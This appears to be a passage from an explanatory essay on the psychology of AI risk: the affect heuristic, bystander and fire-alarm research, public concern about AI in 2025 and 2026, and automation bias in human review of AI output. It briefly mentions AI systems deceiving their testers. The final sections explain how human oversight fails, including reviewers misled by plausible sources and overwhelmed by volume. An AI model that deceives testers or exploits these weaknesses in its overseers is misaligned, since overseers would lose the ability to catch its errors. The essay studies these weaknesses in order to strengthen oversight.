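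The third row is the most relevant to AI. Someone who rates the risk of AI at 6 out of 10 and then reads about its benefits might lower the rating to about 5.4. Years of using a helpful product could have a larger effect than reading one paragraph, but the experiment does not show that enthusiasm for a technology makes alarmed people indifferent to its risks. It did not cover AI, and it measured general ratings of riskiness rather than estimates of the chance of extinction.

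The experiment also does not show that feelings are responsible. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor Finucane's team demonstrated this, and they mention later research in which recalling examples influenced judgements of risk more than feelings did. People may instead read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The prediction in the last row may have failed because participants sensibly assumed that a dangerous, useless technology is unlikely to stay in use.

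The affect argument also has two versions. Wiggins argued that the thought of extinction by AI arouses little feeling of any kind. The successful replication of Finucane's experiment does not support him, because the experiment concerns people who overlook a technology's risks when they feel good about it. It supports the version in which people overlook AI's risks because they like AI, but this applies to fewer people than one might think. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, used by Trippenbach and colleagues, only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The affect heuristic also predicts that people who fear AI will think it less useful, yet many of those most worried about extinction expect AI to outperform humans at nearly all mental work.

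### The smoke-filled room

Research on the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present, began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing, but historians have since questioned that account. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room.

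| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students, if each had acted as if alone (calculated) | 98% |

The last row follows from the first. If each student had a 25 per cent chance of not reporting the smoke, and they decided independently, all three would fail to report it only 0.25³, or about 2 per cent, of the time, so at least one would report it 98 per cent of the time. For that figure to fall to 38 per cent, each student's chance of reporting the smoke must have fallen from 75 per cent to about 15.

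Three of the eight three-person groups reported the smoke. Eight groups are too few to measure the rate well, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent. But even 76 per cent is far below 98, so the students were clearly influencing one another.

Yudkowsky's post *Bystander Apathy* first explains the bystander effect by diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act. The other usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry, looks around to see whether anyone else is worried, and sees only people who are hiding theirs. For AI, making a particular agency responsible for responding would address diffusion of responsibility, while publishing how worried people are would address pluralistic ignorance.

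### How often bystanders help

The smoke experiment is an extreme case. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If readiness to help follows a bell curve, this would reduce a 75 per cent chance of helping to about 63 per cent. If three people each had a 63 per cent chance of helping and decided independently, at least one would still help 95 per cent of the time.

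The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, apparently because people recognise those faster and more clearly. The clarity of the danger seems to matter here rather than its size, so the bystander effect could still apply to AI even if nothing is more dangerous than extinction. A man with a knife is plainly an emergency, but most people would find an AI system that deceives its testers a more ambiguous sign of danger, like a little smoke.

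In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 per cent of cases, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by calming people or pulling them apart. Each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10 per cent.

The fact that victims usually got help doesn't contradict the bystander effect, because most individuals still stood by. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than 4 intervened. The researchers also didn't exclude friends of the people fighting, who have more reason to step in. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* adds that the cameras covered areas full of bars and nightclubs, where alcohol may have made some bystanders bolder.

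One person can break up a fight or report smoke, so a crowd of 16 needs only one who is willing. Hundreds of researchers and executives have already raised the alarm about AI. In 2023 they signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The bystander experiments end when someone raises the alarm, so they don't cover what happens when the people who hear it disagree about whether the danger is real, or when reducing it would take the cooperation of several governments.

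### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky built a broader argument on the smoke experiment. He wrote that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. In his view, a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He predicted that signs of dangerous AI, like the smoke, would always be open to dispute. Because no event would make it socially safe for everyone to act at once, he argued, people waiting for one would wait too long.

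Yudkowsky also argued that experts would not see the moment coming. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

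The panel's silence is good evidence that its members had no detailed model of progress. The historical cases are weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky chose forecasts that had proved wrong. A fair test would count every confident forecast that some technology was decades away, including the correct ones, as well as forecasts like Herbert Simon's that predicted a technology too early.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that even fires don't have fire alarms of the kind Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, ten people died in the restaurant. Some were reportedly reluctant to leave before they had finished eating or paid, although Grace was unsure how well supported that explanation was.

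Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested how another person's behavior affects responses to a fire alarm. The alarm sounded while each of 150 participants was doing a task alone, beside an actor who ignored it, or beside an actor who got up and left. Compared with participants who were alone, those beside the passive actor were less likely to leave, and those beside the active actor were more likely to. The pattern also appeared in virtual reality, though the passive actor had less influence there. This suggests that people still take cues from one another when an alarm sounds, and that one person who visibly takes it seriously can make others more likely to leave.

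Grace tentatively accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but disagreed about how they overcome it. She thought concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to do the same. She also suggested that alarms help by giving cautious people something to point to other than their own judgement. A safety test run by outsiders could do this for AI, because an employee who wants to delay a release can defend that position more easily with a failed test than with a feeling of unease.

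Experts may depend less than untrained people on what others tell them. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on how people escape fires, mentions a study that found this difference.

### Public concern in 2025 and 2026

If Yudkowsky is right, opinion should stay roughly as confused as it is now until very late, whatever happens in the meantime, whereas if Grace is right, it should shift in steps as evidence and arguments spread.

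Events up to 2025 gave Yudkowsky some support. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and few people searched online for "AI extinction". Worried people may have been waiting for others to move, but they may also have cared more about other things, since people in the same team's survey ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. If pluralistic ignorance explains the inaction, people should underestimate how many others are worried. A survey could test this by asking respondents how worried they are and how worried they think other people are.

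In October 2025 the same team tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, explain the result partly by availability, since people can easily picture a lost job or a harmed child. They also say that people avoid reminders of death, but a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce a classic experiment on such reminders. The test's own results also fit that explanation poorly, because some of the stories that made the children theme powerful were about teenagers who had killed themselves, and messages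 about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction. People may instead have thought job losses were more likely, or easier to do something about. The test compared messages with one another, so it can't show whether the weakest would have moved people more than no message.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to testing how opinions change. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes, then took part in a longer discussion that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject,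 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

That looks like concern growing gradually, and most among newcomers. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced tended to leave early, the true change was smaller. The survey also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the audience. Of the respondents, 93 per cent already thought AI risk should be a global priority, whereas the subjects in the bystander experiment sat with two actors who stayed calm.

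The largest shift came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon issued a public warning when he left Anthropic. In that month's newsletter, "AISN #81", the Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to AI risk. In October the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Coxon's role resembles that of the actor who got up and left. The surge fits Grace's account better than the idea that opinion stays the same until the end. Yudkowsky could reply that the danger is still in dispute, as Marcus's response to Coxon showed, and that people can pay attention to a danger without acting on it. He could add that someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs rather than extinction. Whether the concern lasts will be a better test than how quickly it rose.

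### What public concern is evidence of

Explaining away people's calm or alarm about AI can at most cancel the evidence that their reaction provides. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose that the danger from AI is equally likely to be serious or slight, and that anyone who studies the question has a 60 per cent chance of becoming worried if it is serious and a 40 per cent chance if it is slight. One worried person then raises the probability of serious danger from 50 to 60 per cent. If ten people study the question independently and all become worried, the odds of serious danger rise to 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

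If only one of the ten studies the question and the other nine copy him, the probability stays at 60 per cent. Likewise, ten people who independently end up calm would lower the probability to about 2 per cent, but one calm person and nine imitators would lower it only to 40 per cent. In the smoke experiment, the actors' calm gave the student no evidence about the smoke, because they were following instructions.

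Most people probably form their opinions about AI more by copying others than by studying the subject independently. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, but many of them must have been relying on the same few experts. Likewise, the millions who grew worried after Coxon's warning add little evidence beyond what he knew himself. A sceptic can reasonably discount them as followers, but the same objection applies equally to the millions who were calm in August because everyone else was.

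### Acting before the alarm

Without the psychological findings, the argument from affect reduces to the truism that a useful technology can also be dangerous, and the argument from availability reduces to little more.

Another part of the fire alarm argument still holds, because it does not depend on people's fear of looking foolish. Suppose that preparing for a dangerous kind of AI takes five years, and that an unmistakable sign of it would come two years before the danger. Anyone who waits for the sign will be ready three years too late. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in 30 years, people would start thinking about it now, or at least draw up a schedule of what to do and when.

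The spaceship comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, because everyone could see the spaceship through a telescope, whereas people disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming. Early preparation also costs money, and some of it may be useless if AI develops differently than expected. Grace, who takes the risk seriously, doubted that the lack of an alarm was itself a reason to act before being convinced. But it is fair to ask both sides for a schedule. People who think it is too early to act can say which results would change their minds and how long the necessary work would then take, and people who want to act now can say which results would persuade them to stop.

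## Automation bias and human oversight of AI

Companies and governments often plan to make AI safer by having a person check its output and overrule it when necessary. This may fail if the person trusts the machine too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it causes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice, like a driver who follows a satnav onto a closed road. They make an omission error when they miss something the machine failed to flag, like a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

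Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that automation bias can erode people's ability to control an AI system. If they are right, human reviewers are a weak safeguard, because they will approve most of what they see, including the rare output that does serious harm. This prediction is about behaviour, so it could hold even if trusting the machine were reasonable. But for it to hold, the effect must be large and must occur even in trained reviewers who know that the machine makes mistakes.

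The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes overriding or stopping them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may be trusting the output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that suppliers of these systems must enable this awareness. A supplier might therefore satisfy that clause with a clear warning, whether or not the warning changed what reviewers did. After an amendment in July 2026, the requirements apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis.

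### Students in a flight simulator

Some of the clearest evidence comes from early research on aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

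| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (calculated from the total) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed the right answer. On average they thought the aid announced only 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors.

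They still did better overall. With the aid, they gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and lost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about 20 per cent of events. But this calculation treats all events as equally important. If one of the missed events had been an engine fire, five extra correct responses elsewhere would not have made up for it.

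Professional pilots are susceptible too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a related study of two-pilot crews.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Much of the later research concerns medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that relying too much on automated advice could lead people to adopt wrong judgements. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies that analysed right and wrong AI advice separately. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, though experts and more confident people were less likely to follow it.

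For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table's last two columns show what the average accuracy would be if 30 or 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way.

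| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average, 30% wrong | Average, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The fall from 80 to 20 per cent is the difference between radiologists' accuracy with good advice and with bad advice. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists can be misled, but only weak evidence about whether they are better off without AI, because the published results don't include their accuracy when working alone. If inexperienced readers were right 65 per cent of the time without help, a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would make them slightly less accurate, and one that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would make them much more accurate.

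### Comparing with people working alone

A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI system without having been influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), when the AI was wrong and doctors could see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57 per cent of consultations. When the AI was wrong but ran in the background, where they couldn't see it, they still gave its diagnosis in 40 per cent. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could have been due to chance.

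The strongest comparison with unaided doctors is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026, and Sánchez summarises them. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. False alarms were equally common in both groups, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

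These percentages are the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next one. Per 10,000 women, the AI group had about 64 cancers found at screening and 16 found later, compared with 50 and 18 in the other group. So the improvement came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and the small drop in later ones could have been chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the trial didn't measure this.

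The trial does not rule out automation bias among the radiologists. They may have overlooked some tumours that the AI missed, as the students overlooked unannounced events, and still found more overall. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten British screening readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers when reading alone, but 39 per cent when using an AI system that had missed them all. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the study provides little evidence about how often this happens in a clinic.

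Doctors may also get worse at working without AI once they are used to having it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided bowel examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so different patients or some other change could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that compares AI-assisted doctors only with its current unaided doctors will overestimate how much the AI helps.

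### Studies with language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, while doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average score on them was about 62 per cent. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, but the trial had no untrained or unaided group, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

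In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) established a baseline by having 46 doctors first answer questions about skin disease unaided. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

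When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because these doctors had looked at the evidence, as a careful reviewer should. An AI system that could find plausible support for a wrong answer might mislead even people who check the evidence.

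The two studies used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models give wrong advice less often, but their errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see errors may stop checking for them.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

People also reject good advice from machines. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74, though GPT-4 alone scored 92. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a later trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. They still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

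Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In their first experiment, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

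They found this in all five of their studies (2,367 participants in total), but nobody seems to have published a large direct replication. Related experiments have had mixed results. In a series published in 2019, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency now called algorithm appreciation. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 people whether they would rather have a human expert or an algorithm invest their money. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), too close to the midpoint of 4 to show a preference.

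Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person judging a human would respond more favourably than one judging an AI about 56% of the time. They also found that responses varied with the subject and that the aversion often resulted from how researchers had studied it.

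### Why people over-trust in one study and under-trust in another

Research on algorithm aversion and research on automation bias mostly measure different decisions. Dietvorst's participants decided whether to use a model after seeing its mistakes. Skitka's students already had an automated aid and had to keep checking it while doing something else. The same person could refuse to let software choose her investments and still miss an error in a spreadsheet she uses every day.

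People's beliefs about what AI does well also matter, as does the effort of correcting it. MIT Sloan describes an analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as with forecasting a product's sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. In the same experiment, people who liked AI also corrected fewer, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) a wrong AI classification swayed most doctors whatever their attitude to AI.

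Some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary trust in advice. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong first opinion from AI as after one from a colleague. Replacing the AI with a human adviser might therefore not make reviewers more sceptical.

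### Whether relying on a good system is an error

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 mistakes, and the reviewer would disagree with 40 of them, but also with 190 of the AI's correct answers. The AI is right in 83 per cent of these disagreements, so a reviewer who cares only about average accuracy should defer to it.

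Gigerenzer judges a shortcut by whether it works where people use it, and would therefore count this trust as a good heuristic. In Skitka's experiment it was clearly an error, because the students had instruments that were always right. A reviewer who always defers to the AI is as accurate as it is, but he catches none of its 50 mistakes, so he is useless as a safeguard. If one of those mistakes could be catastrophic, he should investigate all 230 disagreements further. This takes time, so an employer who judges reviewers by speed will discourage it.

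### What reduces the bias

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but it didn't reduce their omission errors. Even the partial benefit of this lesson contrasts with the flood experiment, where warnings about hindsight bias didn't help. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" or adding a second person.

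These results give limited support to the awareness clause in Article 14, since even the students who knew about the bias followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They also raise doubts about the article's stricter rule that two people must separately confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. However, Skitka's pairs sat together, and the second student had arithmetic problems to solve. Two people who judge separately might do better. If each missed 35 per cent of errors independently, only 12 per cent would get past both, though a persuasive false source could mislead them both.

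Accountability may reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Explanations have been less effective. In an experiment described by *AI Consilium*, showing doctors a visual explanation of the AI's advice did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

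Experience may protect against automation bias in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63 per cent. But even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were often misled, so employers cannot assume that experience is enough to prevent automation bias.

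### Human review without the bias

Much of the case against relying on human review does not depend on automation bias. If an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, a company needs about 42 people checking for eight hours a day. If the system writes code that its reviewers can't follow, they will miss faults in it however suspicious they are. Both problems are likely to grow as AI becomes faster and more capable.

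If the automation bias findings were wrong, AI safety arguments would lose the claim that reviewers will approve errors they could have caught. Experiments support that claim, but the rate varies too much between tasks to assume a figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of 560 assessments, while the students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong instructions they received.

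A reviewer who catches 65 per cent of errors is useful when the errors are misfiled invoices, but that rate is far too low when a single error could cause a catastrophe. A company that relies on human review could measure its reviewers' rate by planting known errors in their work and counting how many they catch. Without such a measurement, there is little evidence either that human review makes an AI system safe or that it is worthless.
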